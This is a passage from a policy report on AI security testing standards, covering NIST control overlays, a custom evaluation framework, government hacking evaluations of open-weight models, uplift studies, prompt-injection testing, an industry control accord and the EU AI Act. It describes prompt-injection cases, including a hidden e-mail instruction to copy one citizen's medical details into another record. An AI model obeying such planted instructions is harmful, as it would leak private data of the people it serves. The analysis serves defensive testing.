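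There are reasonable arguments for leaving agents until last. Researchers have studied attacks on predictive systems for much longer, so advice about them is less likely to go out of date. An agent also contains a generative model, and NIST intends organisations to combine overlays, so the agent volume could build on the generative one. But the delay has a drawback, because CAISI, which is part of NIST, was treating the security of agents as urgent. It published its request for information from the public on 8 January 2026, the same day that NIST released the outline.

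Many of the people who answered CAISI wanted NIST to extend its existing documents to agents, which an overlay would do. There is no sign that their answers moved agents up the list. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's page under its new name, still listed the same five proposed uses in October 2026. It listed no draft later than the January outline, although NIST had hoped to publish the first full draft by the end of June. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

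So the public helped to start the project and set its pace, but comments had no visible effect on which use came first.

Comments have even less influence over which threats are chosen. NIST builds each overlay by matching the attacks in its own catalogue to controls in SP 800-53, so an attack missing from the catalogue is likely to be missing from the overlay. Apostol Vassilev, who leads the work on the catalogue, also presented the overlay project with Victoria Pillitteri. NIST intends the catalogue to have this influence, and describes the November 2026 draft as a common language for other standards and future guides.

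The January outline discusses 11 controls in detail and names almost 50 more that NIST might include. Several concern testing. Organisations would scan for weaknesses when they first deploy a system, after significant changes to the model or the data and software that feed it, and at regular intervals. Penetration testing is among the possible additions. The outline, like the European Standard, sets no pass mark. It says that organisations should not deploy a model that fails their quality measures, but lets each organisation choose those measures.

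The overlays are optional, and NIST assumes that an organisation using them already has a security programme with NIST's controls for systems of "moderate" impact. This suits federal agencies and large companies. A small company would have to do a lot of other work before using the overlays as NIST intends, although it could still borrow individual suggestions. NIST has asked whether it should change this assumption.

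### Letting each organisation choose

NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework leaves organisations to choose which uses and threats to test. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which announced the draft on 7 August, describes a four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own tests. The draft covers everything from simple statistical models to agents, and NIST took comments on it until 6 October.

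The method starts from what the organisation wants to learn about its AI system. The result is a "TEVV-Athlon", a set of tests made up of "Events" and "Tools". These produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the qualities the organisation wants to measure. NIST works through an example and gives advice on running the tests.

A company might want to know whether its AI office assistant can safely read mail from strangers. It could hold one Event in which a red team sends malicious e-mails and another in which employees use the assistant normally for a week. Its Tools might include a simulated mailbox and a program that checks where each file went. The company could then measure how well the assistant resists hijacking, how accurate it is and how often employees approve a request without reading it. NIST's ARIA trial also combined several kinds of test, but NIST chose the tasks.

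ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts the framework with "one-size-fits-all tests". This flexibility is its main advantage, because a hospital and a bank face different risks, and each knows its own work better than NIST does. The framework can also cover a new kind of AI system without waiting for NIST to write a volume about it.

Letting organisations choose which threats to test has drawbacks. They can only choose threats they know about, and many will never have heard of attacks such as planting instructions in an agent's memory. A company that sells AI also has an incentive to choose tests that its product will pass. Both problems would be smaller if organisations had to list the attacks in NIST's catalogue that they left out and explain why. Results from different custom tests will also be difficult to compare, so a buyer choosing between two assistants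 would need to run the same tests on both.

### Government direction

CAISI's priorities come from the Secretary of Commerce. According to Pillitteri and Vassilev's presentation, Secretary Howard Lutnick told it in June 2025 to make voluntary agreements with developers and work on security guidance. It was also to evaluate American and "adversary" AI systems, including for possible security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence", coordinate tests with other agencies, and guard against burdensome foreign regulation.

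By September 2025 CAISI had completed 10 voluntary pre-release tests of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and had evaluated more than 20 American and Chinese models after release. The voluntary tests settled in August 2026 also focus on national security, since they concern models' hacking ability.

Government direction can produce test results quickly, as it did with the Chinese model Kimi K3. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, by 27 July. NIST published its joint assessment with UK AISI on 23 July.

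One of the assessment's two tests, ExploitBench, was developed by Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser, and credits each step towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The most serious result is an attack that can run any code the attacker wants. The best models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 never did.

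In the second test, "The Last Ones", the model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable models had completed it in six or seven of ten. This shows that Kimi K3 can carry out the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to about 45%. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one might be, because it had no defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms.

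The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the most those models could do. Kimi K3 kept its own safeguards, but they did not stop it from attempting the attacks. In its hijacking test of GLM-5.2, however, CAISI left the American models' safeguards on. Both decisions make sense, because a hacking test should show the worst a criminal could do with a model, while a hijacking test should show how well a customer's system would resist hijacking.

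The government had a good reason to hurry. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't recall them or stop others from removing the model's safeguards. UK AISI was already tracking how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones at hacking, and planned to add Kimi K3 when its weights came out. Such findings can quickly go out of date. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that in December, less than five months after July's reassuring joint assessment, Kimi K3's successor matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three new and better-defended simulated networks.

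But the joint assessment covered only Kimi K3's ability to attack, not whether strangers could hijack an assistant that ran on it. Google DeepMind's adaptive attacks later hijacked such an assistant in nearly every scenario. A company that read only the July headlines might have thought Kimi K3 was fairly harmless and connected it to a mailbox.

### Measuring help for a human attacker

Tests like The Last Ones measure what a model can do by itself. A related measure, which researchers call "uplift", is how much a model adds to what a person can do. On 24 November 2026, CAISSI released SP 2400-801, a draft guideline on measuring uplift, through NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

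A typical uplift study randomly divides volunteers into two groups and gives both the same task, usually a safe substitute for a dangerous one. One group can use AI, and the other has only ordinary tools such as a search engine. If 20 of 40 volunteers finish the task with AI and 12 of 40 without it, the uplift is 50% minus 30%, or 20 percentage points.

Comparing the two groups matters because a model's detailed answer about something dangerous can add little to what people could find online. A model that fails to complete an attack alone can also still help a skilled person finish it faster. However, uplift studies need many volunteers. In this example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 42 points, so even a large measured effect could be due to chance. The volunteers must also resemble the people who might misuse the model, since students and professional hackers may benefit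 very differently.

SP 2400-801 could therefore help the government decide which models need stronger safeguards against misuse, but it would be of little use to a company that wants to know whether a malicious e-mail can hijack its AI assistant.

### Testing what NIST can measure

Sometimes the available data and scoring methods largely determine what gets tested. In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Like Scale's private DualChem questions, the exclusive data keeps developers from training their models on the answers.

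The approach also limits which areas can be tested first, because each needs suitable data that developers have not already used and a reliable way to mark the results. Checking whether a system has correctly identified an object in a picture is easy if someone has already labelled the picture. Deciding whether an agent should have shared a document is much harder, as the undecided cases in NIST's ARIA trial suggest.

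Practical limits also affected the Kimi K3 assessment. Because of how the model was hosted, the two institutes ran only some of their hacking tests. They based its overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone, while other models' scores came from a wider range of tasks. NIST rightly disclosed this and gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error, but that margin cannot show how the model would have done on untested kinds of hacking.

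Hacking is unusually easy to measure because a program can often check whether an attack worked. That is a good reason to automate hacking tests, but it doesn't make hacking more important than harms that need human judgement to assess.

### Which side of AI security gets more attention?

The programmes divide fairly clearly between testing whether a system can be attacked and testing whether it can help an attacker.

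| Programme | Can it be attacked? | Can it help an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| COSAiS overlays | Main subject | Mostly outside the scope, though the developers' volume draws on guidance about misuse |
| TEVV-Athlon | If the organisation chooses | If the organisation chooses |
| Voluntary tests of August 2026 | Not the focus | Main subject |
| Kimi K3 assessment | Not tested | Main subject |
| SP 2400-801 on uplift | Not the focus | Main subject |
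| AI Technology Evaluation | Depends on the area | Depends on the area |

In these programmes, the government's own testing focuses more on whether AI models can help attackers, while protection of the models against attack appears mainly in guidance for others. Earlier evaluations of Chinese models differed in what they tested. CAISI tested whether attackers could hijack DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2. For Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, NIST lists tests of hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics.

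The government published results on Kimi K3's hacking ability within a week of the model's release, but the overlay project still had no full draft of its first volume 14 months after the concept paper. The comparison is a little unfair, since testing one model is a much smaller job than writing five volumes of guidance. Even so, a company could learn how well a new model attacked a simulated network long before it could get an official overlay for protecting an agent.

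A sensible argument for this division of work is that governments can get early access to unreleased models and have secret knowledge about real attackers, whereas a company can test its own assistant for hijacking. But many companies and public agencies lack the skill to do that well, and a shared test would save each of them from inventing its own. CAISI already has a private test for agents, HijackEval. If CAISI ran it on every important new model and published the results alongside the hacking scores, that would correct much of the imbalance.

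### One public agency, four sets of tests

Suppose a public agency uses an AI agent to read e-mails from citizens and file them in the right person's record. The agent can open and change records but cannot send e-mail. A stranger might e-mail the agency a hidden instruction to copy another citizen's address and medical details into the stranger's record. The stranger could then ask to see their own record, which the agency would normally allow.

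Each way of setting priorities would lead the agency to different tests:

| How the agency sets priorities | What it would test first | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the COSAiS order | Access limits, weaknesses in the software and the accuracy of the sorting | Hijacking, until the volume on agents appears |
| Design its own TEVV-Athlon | Misfiled documents, leaks between records and hidden instructions | Attacks that its staff do not know about |
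| Follow the government's tests | Whether the underlying model can hack or help people cause harm | Mistakes and leaks that need no hacking |
| Start with what is easy to measure | Whether the agent files old e-mails as human clerks did | Malicious e-mails unlike anything in the archive |

The January overlay outline would already help the agency somewhat. Sorting e-mails is partly a predictive task, and the outline's advice to give AI agents only the access they need would limit how many records the filing agent could open. Its advice on malicious input is less suitable. It recommends checking incoming data for system commands, much as programmers check web forms for database commands. But a hidden instruction to an agent can be an ordinary English sentence, such as "add the previous applicant's details for comparison", which a filter for computer commands would let through.

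The government's hacking tests are relevant to the agency because The Last Ones starts with the attacker already inside the network, as a hijacked agent would be. If the agent could run programs, a model that was good at hacking might turn one malicious e-mail into an attack on other machines. An agent that can only read e-mail and edit records has far fewer ways to do this. The agency should therefore check which tools the agent has before giving much weight to the model's hacking score.

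The archive test is easy to run because the clerks have already supplied the correct answers. It would show whether the agent is useful, and the agency could repeat it after every update. But an agent could file every ordinary e-mail correctly and still leak medical details whenever a stranger asked in the right way.

The best starting point for this agency is to design its own tests, provided that it takes its list of attacks from NIST's catalogue and not just from what its staff can think of. It should test for hijacking first, because anyone with the agency's e-mail address can attempt it and one successful attack could expose a citizen's medical details. The red team should try to move information between records as well as out of the agency, since this agent would get a perfect score on a test that checked only outgoing messages.

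## Does anyone have to follow these standards?

NIST guidelines and ETSI standards are voluntary unless a customer, legislature, insurer or court requires a company to follow them. All four have done this with older advice on computer security, but there are far fewer examples for AI security testing.

Wallsten and Oh Lam expect that to change. They argue that voluntary frameworks "rarely stay voluntary in effect", because courts are likely to treat a published NIST standard as the benchmark for reasonable diligence, and federal buyers and insurers are likely to build it into their requirements. They give no examples, but there are several in the history of computer security.

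### How voluntary advice gains force

Government purchasing is probably the clearest way that a guideline becomes mandatory. NIST SP 800-171 is a guideline on how contractors should protect sensitive government information, and a standard clause in Defense Department contracts requires contractors to follow it. In 2024, Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million to settle the government's allegations that it had not met cybersecurity requirements in Defense Department and NASA contracts.

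The same could happen with AI. CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies* describes a June 2026 memorandum that updates the rules on how these agencies buy and test AI. They could require suppliers to follow a particular red-teaming standard, which would give MITRE part of what it asked for in 2024. This is a prediction, and no general federal rule of this kind appears to exist.

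Private companies can also require a standard through their contracts. The major card companies created a security standard for businesses that handle card payments, and they enforce it through the banks that process those payments. After thieves broke into shoe retailer Genesco's network in 2010, Visa decided that Genesco had not followed the standard and charged Genesco's banks about $13.3 million. The banks recovered the money from Genesco under their contracts, and Genesco sued Visa to get it back. A bank buying an AI office assistant could likewise write EN 304 223 into the contract without waiting for a government to require it.

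A law can also refer to a voluntary document, and Texas has done this for AI. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through red teaming. The defence also covers a company that finds the violation in an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Some testers in Arlington reportedly found that profile's risk categories too vague to use. The Act doesn't force anyone to follow the profile, but it gives companies a good reason to. However, the Act mainly covers AI that someone builds or uses for certain harmful purposes, such as unlawful discrimination, so the defence would rarely matter after a stranger's e-mail hijacked an office AI assistant.

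Insurers have made individual security practices matter, although the best-known case did not depend on a published standard. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a cyber policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The manufacturer had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password, but Travelers found that it used this only for its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Insurers could ask about AI red teaming in the same way, and a company that answered falsely could then lose its cover, though this is a prediction.

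The argument about courts has a fairly close precedent in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), in which a federal appeals court allowed the Federal Trade Commission to sue a hotel company over weak computer security after three break-ins. Wyndham argued that it had no fair notice of what the law required. The court pointed out that the commission had published a guide in 2007 that advised against many of the practices in question, although the guide was not binding. The case concerned unfair business practices rather than negligence, but a lawyer could similarly cite NIST's attack catalogue and ask why a company never tested for an attack the government had publicly described.

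A company that followed a standard could still lose a lawsuit. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radios, an American appeals court held that an industry's usual practice can fall short of reasonable care. The AI standards are also weak evidence because they set no pass mark. A company could use EN 304 223 to show that it had tested its assistant, but not that the testing was sufficient.

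### Early government access to new models

For the most capable models, the US government has relied on direct pressure and secret tests, with published standards playing almost no part.

In May 2026 the White House invited leading AI companies to watch President Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity, then cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. The draft order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly raised the industry's fear that a "voluntary" review could turn into licensing.

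On 2 June, Trump signed a version with a shorter period, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It lets a developer ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, with the help of a classified test of hacking ability. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The public may have to wait longer than those partners.

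The order also states that nothing in this part authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It gives NIST only a consulting role and, unlike the consultations on agents and control overlays, makes no provision for public comment.

The White House finished the framework for these reviews in early August and declined to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of the contents from people who had attended briefings. The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer has to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. Semafor reported that companies outside the briefings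 may not volunteer for a review they know so little about.

### Is this licensing in practice?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government directed Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, whether in the United States or abroad. Anthropic described this as an export controls directive based on "national security authorities", but the government had not published it, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported.

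The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic had first agreed to a set of security commitments.

While the controls were still in place, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, released it only to a small group of partners. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, reported that OpenAI did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". On 8 July the administration reportedly approved a broad launch.

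Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Adam Conner, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. Developers have seen what happened to Anthropic, so they have good reason to agree when the government asks them to delay a model. The argument has supporters on the right as well as at Conner's liberal think tank. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the June order really set up involuntary approval, and that the treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI proved this prediction right. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also used the term "de facto licensing regime".

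Sacks, however, said after the signing that the order "expressly forbids" a licensing regime, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*. According to another analysis in Just Security, the administration could not lawfully create one without a statute, and courts would quickly stop any attempt. Hoefer, an analyst quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), calls the framework a "pre-release cooperation mechanism". It excludes open models and will probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems, so most developers can release a model without asking anyone.

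Sacks is right about the order, but the disclaimer resolves less than he suggests. It limits only how people may read one section of the order, while the action against Anthropic used a separate power, export controls. The prospect of a court ruling offers little reassurance either, because a developer that loses its best product for weeks has a strong incentive to settle, as Anthropic apparently did, and a settlement leaves the legal question open.

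"Licensing in practice" seems a fair description of what happened to two leading developers in June and July, but it is less clear that a lasting system exists. The evidence comes from one summer, and a developer might cooperate for other reasons, such as sincerely wanting the government to look for dangers. The best test would be a company that openly refused a review and released its model anyway. In some ways the present arrangement is worse for developers than a real licence, because a licensing law would normally include published criteria and a right of appeal.

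Several critics of the administration want stronger rules. Conner wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to disclosure and court review. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) criticises the June order for not making its framework mandatory.

The government's secret test measures how well a model can hack. So even if this is licensing, it does not make anyone follow the standards for testing whether an AI system can be attacked.

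### The accord with six companies

In September 2026 the White House turned to promises. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page agreement that Trump signed on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It says companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

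1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it breaks into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

The third layer resembles the independent testing that MITRE and HackerOne had asked for and goes further than EN 304 223, which only recommends independent testers. But the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

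An auditor also needs a standard to check the controls against. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so for now they will largely decide what the auditor looks for. If they adopted existing voluntary guidance, such as the practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October, it could quickly become the norm at leading AI laboratories.

### The Super Intelligence Force

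On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which soon afterwards told developers to report incidents immediately. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

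*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter on 15 October. It then had 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, jailbreaks and similar problems.

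The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The reporting system could still help testing a good deal if the government shares what it learns, because red teams would then have better evidence of which attacks happen in practice.

### Could the industry set its own binding standards?

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, predicts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that Clayton will implicitly allow the six companies to create a self-regulatory organisation to set safety specifications and standards for responding to incidents. The model would be the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms and that Clayton oversaw as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

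This is Nguyen's forecast, not an announced plan. FINRA's rules are binding because federal law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to join, and a firm that FINRA expels can lose its business. Without a similar law, which the AI companies still lack, an AI body could bind only the companies that chose to join, and they could leave. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, are not among the accord's six signatories.

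Nguyen also suggests that a national laboratory or an FFRDC, such as Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, should help decide what the new body measures. That would give publicly funded researchers an early role. Nguyen wants companies that use AI in finance and healthcare to be members too. Their membership would help with hijacking because they connect models to mailboxes and patient records.

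### What European law requires

The European Union wrote security testing into law with its AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act contains two duties, and neither fits the office assistant very well.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must resist outsiders' attempts to change how they behave. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, evasion attacks and attacks on confidential data.

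Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model, run and document adversarial testing, and protect the model from theft and intrusion.

| | High-risk systems (Article 15) | General-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55) |
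|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Make the system resistant to attack | Test the model adversarially to find and reduce systemic risks |
| Ways to show compliance | Harmonised standards, or other evidence | The code of practice until a harmonised standard exists, or other adequate evidence |
| Original start date | 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2025, with two more years for models already on the market |
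| Enforcement | National authorities | The European Commission, with power to fine since 2 August 2026 |

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the dates when the Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, partly because the supporting standards were late. The rules would apply no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company should check the current text of the Act before relying on the original or the proposed dates.

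An office assistant that summarises and forwards e-mail is probably not high-risk under the AI Act. The developer of the model behind it may have to do adversarial testing, but that testing is meant to find systemic risks, such as the model helping with a serious cyberattack. The Act may therefore give nobody a clear duty to test whether a malicious e-mail can hijack the finished assistant, although EU laws on data protection and product security could still apply. If the same company used the assistant to rank job applicants, Article 15 would become relevant.

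### What a harmonised standard earns

The AI Act sets broad duties and leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. It gains legal effect under the Act once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

Following such a standard is voluntary, but it earns a company a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume that the company meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company that doesn't follow the standard has to persuade them with its own evidence. For some biometric systems, applying harmonised standards in full also lets the provider do its own conformity assessment instead of paying an outside body. Most companies would need a strong reason to give up these advantages, so a harmonised standard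 on security testing would probably influence more companies than any voluntary text so far.

The presumption applies only to what the standard covers. If a standard covered data poisoning but not evasion attacks, the company would still have to prove that it had dealt with evasion.

The Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to evaluating their models for systemic risks, usually with independent evaluators as well as their own staff. They can use the code to demonstrate that they meet Article 55, but it does not give them the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. Signing is optional, and Meta refused. Developers that don't sign have the same legal duty and must show in some other way that they comply.

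ETSI EN 304 223 does not appear to be a harmonised standard under the AI Act, even though it is a European Standard. It developed from the British code, and the Commission asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the Act's standards, including a separate one on cybersecurity. The planned ISO and IEC red-teaming specification will not be harmonised either, because only a European standard can be. A company that follows EN 304 223 can offer its test results to a European regulator as evidence, but the regulator can ask for more.

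## Do public money and open comment keep the standards impartial?

Voluntary standards can end up in contracts, laws and court cases, so it matters who shapes them. Public money pays for much of the research, and open comment lets outsiders object to a draft. Critics still worry mainly that companies dominate the comments, that testers depend on the developers they test, that governments steer the results, and that many people can't afford to take part.

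### Do companies dominate the comments?

CAISI's 2026 request for information on AI agents is a good case to check, because Wallsten and Oh Lam published a list of substantive comments. It names 71 different commenters, one of which, CrowdStrike, filed twice. Sorted by type, they look like this:

| Type of commenter | Number | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 39 | 55% | OpenAI, Okta, JPMorgan Chase |
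| Trade and industry associations | 13 | 18% | TechNet, Frontier Model Forum |
| Universities and their research centres | 5 | 7% | Princeton, CSET |
| Think tanks and non-profit policy groups | 5 | 7% | Foundation for Defense of Democracies, Partnership on AI |
| Standards bodies | 2 | 3% | OpenID Foundation, SC 42's Japanese national body |
| Public bodies | 1 | 1% | California Privacy Protection Agency |
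| Projects and groups that are hard to classify | 6 | 8% | Aegis Protocol |

Companies and their associations therefore make up 73% of the list, or 82% if all six unclear cases are really businesses. Most of the companies sell AI, software or advice, and few are mainly customers. There is no consumer group or trade union. (The Consumer Technology Association represents the electronics industry.)

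However, Cybersecurity Dive reported that more than 930 organisations and individuals had commented, so the list covers fewer than 8% of commenters. It omits some detailed comments, including those of two coalitions whose views the Center for Cybersecurity Policy summarised. The full docket probably contains many more comments from private citizens, although a short letter is less likely to influence a technical guideline than 20 pages from Microsoft.

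Submitting a large majority of the comments doesn't by itself give companies control over the guidance. NIST doesn't count comments as votes, and companies know more than anyone else about how agents fail in practice. Wallsten and Oh Lam also argue that the market is too fragmented for capture, in which an industry bends a public body to its own interests. The commenters include model developers, cloud providers, identity companies and makers of monitoring tools, and no single group is concentrated enough to define the guidance alone.

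Small companies could still suffer. ACT, the association of app developers, warned that guidance written with giant cloud providers in mind could shut them out. If NIST recommended that a separate team monitor every agent around the clock, Microsoft could easily comply, but a five-person company selling an office assistant could not. Wallsten and Oh Lam take the warning seriously but don't consider the problem major at present, because the market is so fragmented. They describe ACT as the only commenter to raise the competition problem directly, though TechNet wanted agent identification systems to be interoperable so that new companies could still enter the market.

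They instead see a risk in the standards process itself, because NIST may have to choose one company's design for identifying agents. GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposed an "Agent Name Service" that ties an agent's identity to a domain. Okta and the OpenID Foundation have their own approaches. If NIST adopted one of these, every other company would have to make its products work with it, and its developer would gain an advantage without having dominated the public comments.

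The argument about fragmentation also has a weakness, because companies that compete over designs can still agree that they don't want strict rules. At least nine of the 13 associations asked for voluntary guidance, and TechNet warned against "premature, overly prescriptive, or one-size-fits-all requirements". It preferred guidelines that define results and leave the method to the company. That is reasonable, but such guidelines need a measurable result, and none of the main texts on AI security testing sets a pass mark for resisting attacks.

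The comments can't have caused this, because NIST's guidance was always going to be voluntary and most of the other texts came earlier. The closest thing to a documented industry success is the British government's removal of red teaming from its draft code, but nobody outside the government knows who objected. Industry supplies most of the detailed comments and could plausibly weaken a standard, but the public evidence doesn't show that it has captured one.

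### Do testers depend on the companies they test?

A government institute can test a released model much as any customer would, but it can test an unreleased one only if the developer agrees or a law requires the developer to give access.

In May 2026 CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, which lets testers measure what a criminal could do after getting past the safeguards. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. A developer that disliked the results could make its next model available later, for less time or not at all.

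Institutes and developers also do research together, as they did on the public hijacking competition, which several developers sponsored. Without that partnership, CAISI would have had to pay for a similar competition or use older attacks.

Money is less of a problem for CAISSI's impartiality than it might seem. CAISSI has a public budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support, which is a little awkward because CAISSI tests the company's models. But a bigger public budget would also make CAISSI less reliant on the companies' help, although it wouldn't give it access to a model that a company keeps secret.

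The institutes have published results that must have been unwelcome to developers, which is a good reply to the charge of dependence. CAISI reported that new attacks hijacked an Anthropic model 81% of the time, and the competition paper reported that all 13 models failed. Developers also have a selfish reason to cooperate, since they would rather learn about a flaw from a government tester than from an attacker.

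But both examples involved models that were already available. The agreements on unreleased models are harder to judge, because NIST's announcement does not explain who decides whether to publish a result, or whether the developer can ask for changes first. The announcement emphasises information for the government and voluntary improvements to products. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a commentary that favours a stronger institute, reports that later in May the Department of Commerce removed, without explanation, the section of its website on the three agreements.

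Some confidentiality is necessary because a report on an unreleased model could reveal trade secrets or an attack that still works. The agreements could allow for this by giving the developer a fixed period, such as 90 days, to fix a flaw before the institute publishes. Readers of a favourable report could then be fairly sure that the institute had been free to publish an unfavourable one.

### Can governments steer the results?

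Some political direction is public and undisputed. When the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained about censorship and regulation in the name of national security. He said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The renamed institute, CAISI, later renegotiated its agreements with developers to reflect his directions.

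A month after the renaming, the AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. This went beyond setting priorities to changing the wording of a guideline. It could also affect testing, because the red teams in Arlington tried out a list of categories that accompanies the framework and includes false and misleading information.

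The British government also changed its institute's mandate in February 2025, when it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Elected governments are entitled to decide what their institutes study, and both governments did so openly. A reader can see that bias is missing from the programme and look for evidence elsewhere. Interference with findings would be much worse, because readers wouldn't know about it.

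The events of 2026 are harder to interpret. In April, CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, lost the post after four days. Transformer reported that the White House stepped in, partly because it disliked Anthropic, Burns's former employer. ABC News described Burns as fired, whereas Mitchell described a change of plan and withdrew an earlier statement that Burns would leave CAISI altogether. The removal is well established, but the motive is not. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. In November, the head of NIST was still also serving as CAISI's acting director.

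The reported limits on publishing matter more for impartiality. In June, the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources who said officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the new executive order on AI and cybersecurity (reported in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Ted Budd, a Republican senator, raised the reported pause in a letter to two White House officials, published on 30 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones.

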